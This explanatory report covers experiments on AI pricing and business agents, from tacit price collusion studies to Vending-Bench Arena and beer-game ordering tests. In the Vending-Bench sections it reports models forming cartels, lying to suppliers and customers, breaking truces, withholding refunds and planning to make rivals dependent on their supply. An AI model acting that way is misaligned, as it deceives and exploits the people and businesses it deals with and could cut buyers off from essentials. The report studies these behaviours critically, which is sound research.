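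Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, defined here as the price at which neither firm could earn more in that round by changing its own price alone, was about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.93. Unlike the benchmark in the electricity experiment, this competitive price is already well above cost, so percentages from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

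GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and how far above depended on the wording of its instructions. One set ended by telling the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability", which a manager could easily write without any thought of collusion. That set led to higher prices than one reminding the agent that a lower price usually sells more, and profits came close to those of a monopolist.

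To find out what was driving the prices, Fish and her co-authors rewound finished runs, replaced the agent's notes with a passage about avoiding a price war, and let it set a price again. The new prices were substantially higher. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because it shows that changing the text changes the price. In a later version of the paper, they report that the main findings also hold for GPT-5.2, as well as with random noise and unequal demand.

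However, the effect varies a lot between models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using 21 runs for each set of instructions. With the wording about profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. With the reminder about lower prices, 29% ended above the competitive price.

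Companies may soon stop writing their agents' instructions themselves. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a second language model study the results of two-firm markets and rewrite the sellers' instructions. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level, although total profit had barely changed. The new instructions favoured keeping a stable discount relative to the competitor and avoiding ties, and they also worked in markets not used in the rewriting. Tian had explicitly forbidden the second model to use the instructions as a secret channel. Both sellers received the same text, which is a weakness because real rivals would probably share instructions only if they bought their agents from the same supplier.

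In all these markets, a formula represents the buyers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used language models on both sides, with five sellers and five buyers of an unspecified metal. In each of 30 rounds, buyers posted bids and sellers posted asking prices, and the market matched those that overlapped. Each lot was worth 80 dollars to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90.

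| Condition, with GPT-4.1 as seller | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Sellers cannot message one another | $87.71 |
| Sellers can message one another | $90.52 |
| Messages, and a warning that a monitor reads them | $86.24 |
| Messages, and a threat from the chief executive to shut down agents with thin margins | $96.26 |
| Messages, the warning and the threat | $96.16 |

Without messages, sellers did not keep their asking prices above the competitive level after the first ten rounds, so there was little successful tacit collusion. With messages, they asked for higher prices, but their total profit was $451, compared with $613 without messages. They earned more on each sale, so they must have made far fewer sales. The threat from the chief executive had the largest effect, and the warning about monitoring barely offset it.

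Buyers kept prices down here by refusing to buy, which a grid operator or a hospital often cannot do. The result is reassuring for ordinary goods but much less so for essentials.

### Is anyone punishing price cuts?

Two competing agents may charge high prices for a simpler reason than collusion. For example, an agent may misjudge demand or follow a rule of thumb such as charging twice the cost. In that case, it will not retaliate if a rival undercuts it.

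Fish and her co-authors looked for punishment and found that an agent's price tended to follow its competitor's previous price. But Tran and Yu (2026) report in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that, in this market, a firm that cares only about today's profit would also cut its price by 29 to 44 cents for each euro its rival cuts. Prices that move together therefore don't by themselves show that agents are punishing each other.

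Tran and Yu used a more direct test. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round (by 10%, for example), and compared the other seller's next prices with those in the untouched original. Q-learning programs clearly punished the cut by responding with one 1.3 times as large, and the seller that had cut first lost money.

Of the nine language models tested in the pricing game, all working from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut, matching a 10% cut in full. Several of the others wrote about price wars but never started one. GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. The eight sessions were shorter than those Fish and her co-authors ran, and prices were still falling at the end of two, so it is unclear which study describes GPT-5.2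 more accurately.

Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two different opponents. One opponent always copied the model's last price. After that training, two copies of the model charged twice their cost and never responded to a price cut, so undercutting was profitable. The other opponent frequently undercut the model. After training against it, two copies also charged twice their cost and earned almost the same profit, but in four of nine training runs they matched a 10% cut so fully that the cut lost money. Prices and profits alone would not have shown this difference between the two pairs.

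The high price is more fragile if nobody punishes undercutting, because a single competitor that tries a lower price can bring it down. But a competitor gains from undercutting only if it has more to sell. A power station already running at full output gains nothing by lowering its price, and neither does a wholesaler with an empty warehouse. Prices can therefore stay high during a shortage even without punishment.

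### When the sellers' agents differ

In most of these experiments, identical agents faced each other. Real companies buy different models, give them different goals and see different data, and Keppo and colleagues tested how much these differences matter. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same type of market as Fish and her co-authors, and ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds.

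| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents that value future profit | 1.80 | 22% |
| One that values future profit, one that ignores it | 1.62 | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| One language-model agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both valuing future profit | 1.78 | 21% |
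| Three agents that value future profit | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four agents that value future profit | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five agents that value future profit | 1.51 | 3% |

Differences in goals or data reduced the price increase by half or more, as the theory predicts. A seller that ignores the future has no reason to avoid undercutting its rival, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably punish a price cut. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model took the lead and the smaller one followed.

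The rows for four and five sellers overstate how much extra competitors help. Keppo and colleagues measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers join. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives it as 1.33 for four sellers in the same model. The four-seller average of 1.63 is about 23% above that, as large an increase as with two sellers.

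Lee tested 11 combinations of models from different companies, using the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek with reasoning turned down as far as possible. Each combination had 20 runs, in which four firms competed for 200 rounds. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopolist could have made over competitors. Firms using only Gemini captured 72%, and those using only DeepSeek captured 24%. Firms using only GPT captured none, because their prices kept drifting above the monopoly level and they lost too many customers.

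Mixing different models in a market did not reduce collusion on average. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini opened with a high price and the others stayed just below it. Gemini earned less from this than Claude or DeepSeek did. Of the mixed markets, only those with one firm per model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

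These findings are fairly consistent. Collusion weakens when agents have different goals or information, but buying agents from different vendors doesn't guarantee either difference. If every seller in a market tells its agent to pursue long-run profit and subscribes to the same price data, two of the conditions for tacit collusion are met, whatever models the sellers use.

Lee's market also gives an idea of how high prices would affect access. Just under 2% of customers buy from none of the four firms at the competitive price, compared with 24% at the monopoly price. Those customers can spend their money on something else. If they could not do without the good, fewer would leave the market, and more would cut back on other things to pay the higher price.

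Garra tried three ways of bringing prices down, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. With the wording about profitability and no intervention, the average was 0.57. Warning the agents in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market lowered it to 0.24. Deducting from profits a penalty that grew with past overcharging lowered it to 0.08, although nobody had told the agents about it. Adding a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47 pushed the average below the competitive level. With only seven runs each, the exact figures are uncertain, but the ranking makes sense. The most effective remedy, a new seller, is also the hardest to find at short notice when a plant or a drug factory is out of action.

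### Traders that hold back

Financial traders, like sellers, can gain by competing less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, studied Q-learning programs that trade a financial asset and can observe its true value. A program that buys more can profit from the gap between value and price on more units, but each purchase pushes the price up and narrows that gap. Each program therefore earns more when the others buy less.

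Tran and Yu calculate that two competing traders in their version of this market would each order 0.71 units for every unit by which the asset's value differs from the market's starting price. If the two acted as a cartel, they would each order 0.53 units for the same difference and earn an eighth more.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that the programs can trade less for two reasons. When others do little random trading, the programs learn to punish a rival that trades too aggressively. When others do a lot of random trading, the programs make a learning error. A large order sometimes loses money through bad luck, and the program then stops placing large orders, so it never learns that they are usually profitable.

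In Tran and Yu's own runs, Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading. But when one trader was made to trade more, the other did not react, and the first profited. Programs that took only the current round into account, and so could not have been deterred by future punishment, traded even less aggressively. With less random trading, the other trader did respond, but too weakly to make aggressive trading unprofitable.

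In the simulation, the learning error disappears when the program also learns from what its other possible orders would have earned. A regulator who treated the error as evidence of a cartel would look for threats that don't exist.

The public loses out either way, because prices reflect what informed traders know only if those traders act on it. If programs held back like this in the markets for gas or grain, the price would probably give less warning of a coming shortage.

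### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary, Assad and colleagues (2024) studied places with two competing stations and found that profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern, since it takes two sellers to keep a price high. The pattern is also evidence against the idea that the software simply helped each station judge its customers better, because a station that adopted it alone should then have gained as well.

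Still, higher margins do not show whether the software was punishing price cuts. Brown and MacKay (2023), also cited by Lee, found that prices rise for everyone when some sellers can change their prices faster than others. This can happen without any learning, because a slow seller has little to gain from undercutting a rival that can respond at once.

The evidence from online shops is similar. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), automated repricing is widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so much of the competition there is between programs. Lee cites Musolff (2022), who found patterns in those prices consistent with tacit collusion. More broadly, Fish and colleagues cite Adams and others (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Those firms may differ from others in many ways, though, so this does not show that the software raised the markups.

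None of these studies provides much evidence about language models, which companies have only recently begun to use for pricing. Keppo and colleagues chose laboratory experiments partly because there are too few public observations of language-model pricing agents in use.

There appears to be no field evidence of tacit collusion between learning agents in electricity markets. A study like the German petrol study would need data on when each plant owner switched to learning software, and nobody seems to publish that. Any margin added by collusion would also be harder to detect than in petrol, because scarcity already raises electricity prices on windless evenings.

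## Language-model agents that run businesses and seek control over supply

Pricing programs can only set prices. An agent that runs a whole business also chooses suppliers, holds stock and writes to its rivals. This means it can try another way to profit, by becoming the supplier that other businesses cannot do without.

An agent seeks *control over supply* when it makes others dependent on it in order to profit from their dependence. A shop that wins customers with low prices isn't doing this, because they can leave for a better offer. Neither is a member of a price cartel, which relies on its rivals to keep their prices up but doesn't control their stock. An agent that controls a rival's supply sets the price the rival pays and can also dictate what the rival charges by threatening to stop deliveries.

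How much this is worth depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a rival normally buys bottles at $1.50 each, sells 20 a day at $2.15, and then runs out. Until its next delivery, an agent with spare bottles can capture roughly the rival's usual margin, either by overcharging the rival or by serving its customers:

gain = bottles per day × (resale price − usual cost) × days until the next delivery.

With delivery in three days, that is 20 × 0.65 × 3 = $39. With delivery in 90 days, it is $1,170, or more if customers will pay a higher price because nobody else has any.

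### A simulated year in the vending trade

Most of the evidence on such agents comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. Its Vending-Bench 2 has an agent run a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. The agent has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests, and one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the published score is the average of five runs.

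The instructions tell the agent to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" (Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, they also give the agent full authority to act without asking a person and warn it that payments are irreversible. Each million tokens (fragments of words) the agent writes costs $100. The score depends only on the final balance.

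In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, there are usually four agents, which run vending machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each agent sets its own prices, sees its rivals' prices and stock, and can send them money, goods or private emails. It pays a fee of $2 a day and drops out after ten consecutive days without paying. Andon Labs scores each agent on its own profit, so an agent benefits from helping a rival only if it gets something in return.

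### From a water cartel to a dependent customer

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, organised a cartel. In one email that Li and colleagues reproduce, it proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. All three rivals joined, according to Claude World. The agreement was explicit, unlike the tacit collusion in the pricing experiments.

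Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and sold sweets at a markup to rivals that were badly short of stock. The markup reached 75% when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ran out. That sale is less worrying than sending rivals to expensive suppliers, because GPT-5.2 got goods it needed and could have avoided the price by ordering earlier. Steering a rival towards a bad supplier is closer to control, since it makes the rival's alternatives worse.

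Opus 4.6 also deceived its suppliers. It told one that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, and got a 40% discount. It had actually bought from others too. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, it also falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists "using supply leverage to dictate a competitor's prices" among the practices of three Anthropic models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In Opus 4.8, Andon Labs found price-fixing but no deception or attempts to gain power over rivals. Opus 4.8 was also a much worse trader, sending about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and often leaving its vending machine mostly empty. An agent that cannot keep its own machine stocked is unlikely to control a competitor's supply,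 so Opus 4.8's cleaner record may partly reflect a lack of skill.

The next model, Claude Fable 5, returned to the earlier pattern. It planned to sell stock to a competitor, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes its reasoning that it could profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This fits the definition almost word for word, but it shows only a plan, and Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

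Fable 5 was the only one of those three models to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. In another set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also wrote about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But Andon Labs found that the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5.

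### Who won in July 2026

In the Arena round of 24 July, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost the sellers $1.50 each, for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) summarises. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so Sol could win nearly all the sales by giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin. If the three had been sharing the market equally, Sol's profit on drinks would have almost tripled until the others responded.

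TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives the numbers of broken truces and the refunds:

| Model | Final balance in the Arena | Truces broken | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 | $655 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 | $8.54 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 | not reported |

Sol won, according to the balances reported by TechFeed, but several press accounts name Opus 5 as the winner. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished first with $11,182, and TechRepublic also presents that sum as the result of a competition. The sum is actually Opus 5's average from the single-player test, where it had no rivals to deceive.

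Opus 5 seems to have gained little from withholding refunds. If both refund totals cover the same six runs, refunding as much as Sol did would have cost it about $108 a run, or 1.5% of its balance. TechFeed also mentions bulk discounts tied to retail prices, which are more relevant to control over supply. A seller that offers a rival discounted stock on condition that the rival keeps its prices up can influence those prices without the rival's trust, because it can withdraw the discount.

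There appear to be no published Arena results for newer models. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in April. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), citing Sam Altman, says it used "clean tactics". As head of OpenAI, Altman had an interest in describing it that way, but Andon Labs later found that GPT-5.5 never accepted a cartel, which supports his description. GPT-5.5's win and Fable 5's defeat suggest that an agent can win without misconduct. They do not show that misconduct is unprofitable, because the models also differ in skill.

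### How common is it?

Striking quotations are poor evidence of how common misaligned emails are, so Li and colleagues, who include Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson, classified all 2,583 emails between agents in 20 Arena runs with 13 models. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to collude or a false factual claim. By that definition, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and every run had some.

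About 65% of these emails contained false claims and about 21% concerned collusion. The remaining 45 or so contained manipulation or threats, the categories most likely to include pressure on a rival that needs stock. The count may miss polite, truthful offers that create dependence, so nobody yet knows how often agents seek control over supply.

The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender's own stock was low. That would raise a rate of 12% to about 18%. The result matters for essentials because it links dishonesty to shortage. But when models from Google or OpenAI, rather than Claude, classified the emails, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues also cannot tell whether agents short of stock misstated facts to obtain goods or were just careless.

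Carelessness explains many of the false claims. Agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73% of cases they had read those records within the previous day. For 131 emails with false claims, the judge model could read a summary of the agent's reasoning, and it found no explicit intent to deceive in any of them. Such summaries can leave intent out, so this doesn't prove that the errors were innocent. A false statement that goods are on their way does the same damage to a pharmacy waiting for them whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

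The study found no sign that stronger models exploited weaker ones, and a model's skill at running a business did not predict how often it misbehaved. Misbehavior rates ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and varied over four times as much between models from the same company as between company averages. Good intentions in an agent's notes don't reliably predict its behavior either. Andon Labs quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejecting collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more", while Li and colleagues found false claims, manipulation and collusion in the same model's emails.

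### What a game about profit can show

Andon Labs' instructions don't ask for deception. Li and colleagues searched 52 archived sets of instructions and found no terms relating to deception or collusion. Still, an agent told to do "whatever it takes" may reasonably treat bluffing as part of the game, as a poker player does. Even an ordinary business goal can make deception attractive. Petersson gives the example of tax fraud in a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarises: someone who gets away with it keeps more money. But models with the same goal behaved very differently, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation.

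Still, a sensible company would add rules of conduct, and the Arena does not test how well agents follow them. TechRepublic cites a different experiment, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. The Arena results are best read as a warning about how agents may behave when their owners mention only profit.

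The simulation also lacks enforcement. Agents in the July round could complain to the management, but they always got the same automatic reply that their report "may or may not be acted upon". A real supplier might discover a lie and refuse to trade, and a real competitor might sue. Opus 4.8's reasoning suggests that penalties would affect its behaviour. In one case it joined a cartel after concluding that the rules did not forbid it, then raised its main drink prices by about 34%. In another it declined because collusion was "probably against the rules".

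Penalties might also push misconduct towards whatever is hardest to detect. Fable 5 colluded and lied to suppliers but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on the risk of detection rather than the harm. If that is right, control over supply is worrying, because an exclusive contract or a conditional discount looks like normal business.

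A harder problem is that the models often know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 considered withholding money from customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". In Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, an Andon Labs co-founder replies that models, unlike people playing a video game, may not be able to reliably tell a simulation from reality. That is a fair concern, but it leaves open how models would behave if their actions harmed real people. In his own slides, Petersson acknowledges that models behave differently in simulations and proposes more realistic simulations or real-world tests.

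### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs has run such tests since 2025, and the agents have mostly struggled to control their own businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude lost money at first and let employees talk it into steep discounts. A later machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded its agent to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In both cases people manipulated the agent, whereas in the Arena agents were misled by other agents.

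The most ambitious test is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and manages two human employees. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that Luna kept ordering candles, bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale, and made scheduling errors that closed the shop for several days.

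An early report by bzh.life said the shop had lost about $13,000. Luna estimated its break-even point at roughly $500 a day, about half of which goes to rent. When an SFGATE journalist visited in September, the shop had no customers and was still losing money. Yet the same model had turned $500 into an average of $7,204 in the Vending-Bench 2 simulation. A real shop has rent, staff and customers who can walk past, so a high score in the simulation is weak evidence that an agent could dominate a real market.

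A café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, may have done better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presents it as a success, and Distill Intelligence reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, though that figure doesn't show whether the café made a profit. None of these accounts describes an agent gaining control over another business's supply. The real businesses were small, and their agents had no competitor that needed to buy stock from them.

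### If the goods were medicine or fuel

The Arena's customers can go without a chocolate bar, and machine owners who dislike a rival's terms can order from a wholesaler instead. The same conduct could cut people off from essentials only if the market were different in several ways.

The dependency would have to last longer than the three days in the bottle example. A hospital may be dependent for months if its only alternative is a factory with a long waiting list. Demand would also have to be inelastic, so that the gain could exceed the usual margin.

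The agent would need to start from a strong position. A newcomer with $500 cannot buy up a country's supply of a drug, but an agent working for a large wholesaler might already manage the stock that hundreds of pharmacies depend on, and would only need to notice that dependence. In the Arena, every agent can see when a rival's machine is empty. A real wholesaler could infer much the same about its customers from their orders.

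The agent would also need authority to change prices, attach conditions or stop deliveries without a person's approval. For example, a fuel depot's agent could offer independent filling stations a discount as long as they keep their pump prices above a certain level. A station can refuse if there is another depot nearby to buy from. Otherwise, it has to accept or sell at a loss, and drivers pay more even though the stations made no agreement with one another. A station that refused might close, and customers with no other station within reach would lose access to fuel.

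Tests of this would need agents at different points in a supply chain, but the agents in the Arena are all retailers. *CoffeeBench* (2026) comes closer because it gives agents several economic roles. A version for essentials would also have to record who went without them, since bank balances don't show that.

An incompetent agent in such a position could do as much harm as a ruthless one. In *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation in which one agent manages 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse, four of the five language-model agents did worse than a simple rule for ordering stock. If pharmacies depended on an agent that managed its warehouse as Opus 4.8 managed its vending machine, they could run out of medicine even if no person or agent had tried to profit from the shortage.

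## Automated ordering during shortages of medicine and food

During a shortage, a purchasing agent that orders too much medicine for its own hospital can leave other hospitals short, even if it isn't trying to control their supply. *Order inflation* is ordering more than one needs because one expects to receive only part of the order. The practice is older than software. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification* quotes a 1924 description of it among retailers whose manufacturers could fill only part of their orders.

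Suppose a supplier has 100 units of a drug, and two hospitals, A and B, need 60 each. The supplier shares out its stock in proportion to orders:

delivery = stock × own order ÷ all orders.

| Order from A | Order from B | A receives | B receives | Demand the supplier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 120 |
| 120 | 60 | 67 | 33 | 180 |
| 120 | 120 | 50 | 50 | 240 |

If A doubles its order, it gets 17 more units and B gets 17 fewer. A needs only 60, so seven units sit in its storeroom while B is 27 short. If B doubles its order too, each hospital gets 50 again, and the supplier receives orders for 240 units when the real need is 120.

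Neither hospital has lied to a market or broken a trading rule. The European laws on manipulation do not apply to a hospital's order for a drug.

Doubling the order was only a guess. To receive exactly 60 of the 100 units, a hospital has to order 1.5 times as much as the other one. If B orders 60, A has to order 90, then B has to order 135, then A 203, and so on. The tenth revision reaches about 3,460 units. At one revision a day, two human buyers would take ten days to reach that number, but two agents could do it in minutes if the supplier's system answered each order immediately. The orders never settle, because 100 units can't give both hospitals 60.

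### Why sensible buyers order too much

Real orders rarely grow this far, partly because a buyer may be left with goods it cannot use. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, modelled retailers who do not know how much the manufacturer will produce. Each retailer weighs the cost of running out against the cost of storing a surplus. If a shortage is possible, every retailer orders more than it would with unlimited supply, but the risk of a surplus limits how much more. A hospital that can cancel orders for free has no such reason to limit its orders.

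Order inflation is one cause of the *bullwhip effect*, in which orders swing more widely the further they are from the final customer. Procter & Gamble noticed it in nappies, where distributors' orders varied more than consumer demand could explain. Companies also cause it by combining small orders into large batches, stocking up during discounts and forecasting demand.

Forecasting has this effect even without a shortage. A shop that sells more than usual this week expects to sell more next week, so it replaces what it sold and orders some extra. If goods arrive at once, Lee and colleagues' model gives

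variance of orders = variance of sales + 2ρσ²,

where ρ is the share of a change in demand that carries over to the next period and σ² is the variance of the unpredictable part of demand. If half of each change carries over, the variance of orders is 75% higher than that of sales. If goods take three periods to arrive, it is 2.8 times as high. The wholesaler then bases its own forecast on these exaggerated orders.

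Lee and colleagues showed that fully rational buyers also produce the bullwhip effect, which earlier researchers had blamed on poor reasoning. Replacing people with better decision-makers would therefore not remove it. A more capable purchasing agent might even calculate more precisely how much to inflate its orders.

*Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* provides field evidence that buyers do this. It analyses 1,370 days of transactions between one supplier and 73 stores, covering 3,251 products. When the supplier ran low, the stores rushed to build up their own stocks, which raised measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%. That increase is modest, but buyers of an essential drug would have more reason to rush than shops.

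The harm from inflated orders depends on who goes short. Sanabria (2026), in *Supply Chain Networks*, proves that when suppliers share goods in proportion to orders, inflated orders redistribute deliveries without reducing the total. That result applies to buyers who have already settled on their best orders, but hospital A guessed and also wastes seven units. Even without waste, redistribution can be dangerous, because the hospital whose software inflates orders the most may not have the sickest patients.

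Inflated orders can also spread a shortage to suppliers that have enough. A hospital might buy half its fluids from a flooded factory and half from an intact one. If it doubles its whole order, the intact factory receives twice its usual order from that hospital and may have to ration customers who never bought from the flooded one.

### AI agents in the beer game

Most tests of AI agents in supply chains use the *beer game*, a teaching exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain, and each decides once a week how much to order from the next one up the chain. Goods usually take two weeks to arrive. The players cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. They pay for holding stock and for failing to fill orders on time.

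*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models by having them play all four roles. Each model completed 30 runs of 25 simulated weeks, and its results were compared with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 groups. Working without help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had costs 77% lower. Older models had roughly double the students' costs.

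| Agent in all four roles | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the whole chain's costs | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The percentages and the costs are slightly inconsistent, since they imply student averages from about 5,900 to 6,900. Even at the higher figure, GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than the student average. A hospital would care more about that run than about the model's average, because patients cannot make up for one month without a drug by having plenty the next.

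Long and colleagues call this instability the *agent bullwhip*. When they repeated the same game with the same customer demand, the retailer's orders hardly changed from run to run, but the distributor's and the factory's varied widely, and the variation grew over the weeks. This happened even when customers bought four units every week. Asking the model the same question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help. The errors were systematic. For example, agents overreacted to unfilled orders or overlooked goods already on their way.

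Overlooking goods in transit matters especially during a shortage, when deliveries are late and many orders are outstanding. An agent that fails to count those orders will place them again, and the supplier then sees the same inflated demand as if the agent had deliberately ordered more than it needed.

A hard limit on spending, set at twice total customer demand, stopped panic orders and cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen, Long and colleagues give a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another, and report that its worst run became 45% cheaper. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week, tested separately from the limit, cut costs by 7% to 25% for these three models. Agents with both better information and a spending limit had costs 50% to 80% below the students'.

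Training helped most, but only when the model learned from the costs of the whole supply chain. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each role on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. This is a problem for medicine, where the hospital, wholesaler and manufacturer are usually different companies and may not want to share their costs.

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), Jiang, Hong and colleagues used larger models (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) and told each agent to minimise its own costs. Weekly demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 units, with the same odds each week, so a surge in one week gave no reason to expect another. The agents still amplified orders, with variance rising by 74% to 82% depending on the models. Ordering by a simple rule based on recent demand produced no significant bullwhip effect.

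Jiang and colleagues stress that their agents ordered much more steadily than people. This was true on average, but the comparison depends heavily on a few extreme human players. In one human study, the average order variance was 8,434, while the median was only about 20. The medians for the AI agents ranged from 12 to 23. A typical agent was therefore about as steady as a typical person, but much less likely to place an extreme order.

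Simple rules can also work badly in a crisis. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) points out that standard formulas can perform poorly when demand or supply conditions change unexpectedly, and that language models can use information written in ordinary language. An agent that reads about a hurricane near a factory could switch suppliers or warn doctors days before a formula would respond, but it could also place a huge order before other buyers do.

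Apparently no published study has tested which of these an agent would do. The beer game has one buyer at each stage, so an inflated order takes no goods from a rival. *AIM-Bench* (2025) adds networks in which a buyer can choose between a normal and a faster supplier, and records how often agents run out of stock, but its buyers don't compete for rationed goods either. The closest evidence is the uncertain link that Li and colleagues found between low stock and misleading messages in the vending-machine simulations. A direct test would need only one supplier, several buying agents, too little stock and a rule for sharing it.

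### Two shortages that no AI agent caused

In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene damaged a factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of the intravenous (IV) fluids used in the United States, according to *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage*. Hospitals use these fluids for many purposes, from rehydration to dialysis. The resulting shortage was the tenth severe shortage of IV fluids since 2001.

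The factory's owner, Baxter, cancelled shipments at first and resumed them on a reduced scale in early October. It allocated its supply according to each hospital's past orders and medical necessity, so a hospital could not get a larger share just by placing a larger order. *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage* (Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 54% of healthcare providers had no more than ten days of fluids left and 17% were starting to cancel elective procedures.

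They also surveyed hospital specialists. Only 17 of about 200 replied, mostly from large urban hospitals, so the numbers are rough and may miss the worst-affected places. Eleven of the 17 hospitals restricted IV fluids, mainly to patients in shock or with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other patients took tablets instead of drips, or drank water and juice. Five hospitals cancelled elective operations, but none cancelled urgent ones or ran out of fluids completely.

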